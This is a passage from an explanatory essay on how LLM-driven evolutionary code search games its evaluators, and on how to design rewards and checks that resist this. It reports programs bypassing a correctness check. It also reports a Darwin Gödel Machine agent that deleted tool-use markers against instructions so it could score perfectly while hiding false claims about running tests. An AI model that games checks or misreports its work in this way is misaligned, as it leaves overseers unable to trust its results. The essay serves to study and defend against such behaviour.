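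Sakana AI then acknowledged that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let some programs bypass the correctness check. It also found exploits in some of the benchmark's tasks, made the evaluation stricter and said it would revise its paper. A program that skips the work runs very fast, so a score that rewards speed is reliable only if the correctness check catches such programs.

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same year. It evolves coding agents, which use a language model to write and edit software. An earlier agent creates each new one by editing its own code. The success rate on one standard set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

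In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. The scoring code checked for markers that showed when an agent had actually used a tool. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The scoring code could then no longer detect false claims, but nothing prevented the agent from making them. As with Eurisko, the remedy is to keep the records that determine the score where the evolving code can't change them.

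### How often do good scores fail to hold up?

The clearest measurements come from programming contests. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved on public tests and rescored them on private held-out tests, for 30 combinations of a run and a problem. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones.

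On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests. Another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 points on the same problem, although its public score had improved. The task alone therefore doesn't determine whether a search will overfit.

A program can do worse on new tests without having used any loophole in the code, because it was lucky on the old tests or its settings suited them too well, so these figures aren't rates of reward hacking. Private tests also wouldn't catch every exploit. The redefined list would pass if the private evaluator also accepted a list's reported length without checking it.

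Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated 36 of the steps that had produced a new best program, giving a model the same prompt ten times for each step. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. If exploits behave the same way, the experimenter has to correct the evaluator rather than just delete the exploiting program, because the same prompt could soon produce a different program with a similar trick.

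### Does knowledge steer the search towards loopholes or away from them?

A language model may make exploits less common by making good solutions easier to find. Shortcuts often spread because they appear before good solutions do, but AlphaEvolve proposed the right bell curve within a round or two, which left little time for a shortcut to spread. The model can also read what the user wants in the problem description, whereas with random mutation the only information about the goal comes from the score.

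On the other hand, the redefined list and the questions that overrode the guards' roles relied on knowledge that isn't used to make random edits. The descriptions and feedback that help a model improve a program may also help it infer how the evaluator works.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose random edits find an exploit once in a billion attempts and the intended solution once in a trillion, while a language model finds each once in 1,000. The exploit was practically unreachable and now appears in almost every long run, but it has also gone from being 1,000 times as common as the intended solution to being equally common. Whether the change helps depends on which scores higher, and an exploit that can report any length will score higher than a list whose length is reported accurately.

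None of these studies compares the two kinds of mutation directly. A fair test would run both against the same evaluator, with the same known loopholes, until they reached the same score, and then count how many winners were exploits. It would need several kinds of loophole, because a model's knowledge should matter most for those that programmers already know about. A model wouldn't know from its training that a soldering iron on the next bench was affecting a circuit, but selection could still favour code that happened to benefit from the iron, as it did in Layzell's experiments.

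### Do these systems still depend on reward design?

AlphaEvolve can't run without an evaluation function, so people use it where they can write one. Its successes in mathematics are mostly constructions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls this difference between finding and checking a "generator-verifier gap" and presents a set of problems chosen because they have it. The successes therefore partly reflect which problems researchers tried, and they don't show that language models would fail at evolving solutions to problems without an automatic check.

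AlphaEvolve users' experience is better evidence that reward design still matters. One participant in the study said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Another, a mathematician, wanted the smallest number of flat cuts that would slice every edge of a shape. The score gave the search too little guidance because most changes left the number of cuts the same. Giving credit for slicing most of the edges would help, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of AlphaEvolve's team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that incomplete answers could lead to complete ones without outscoring them.

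People also had to supply knowledge through the prompt. One problem was to build a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums stayed small. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. With a hint about the type of sequence to try, it reached 380 in the same time, still far below the known maximum of 1,160. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

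Language models make reward design faster and easier. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, an assistant drafted the evaluation function from a plain-language description, so mathematicians who rarely wrote code could run experiments. One said they would have got nowhere if they'd had to write the code themselves. But someone who can't write an evaluation function may also struggle to spot mistakes in one, which makes pictures of the results and independent checks more important.

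A formal proof can remove the uncertainty that a finite set of tests leaves. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that seemed to work for infinitely many cases. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians checked the proofs for the four- and five-dimensional constructions by hand.

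Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. Bérczi lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the jobs that remain with the mathematician, and the same applies to stating a theorem in Lean. If the theorem's definition of a valid set accidentally allows the empty set, a search for the smallest valid set could return the empty set with a correct proof.
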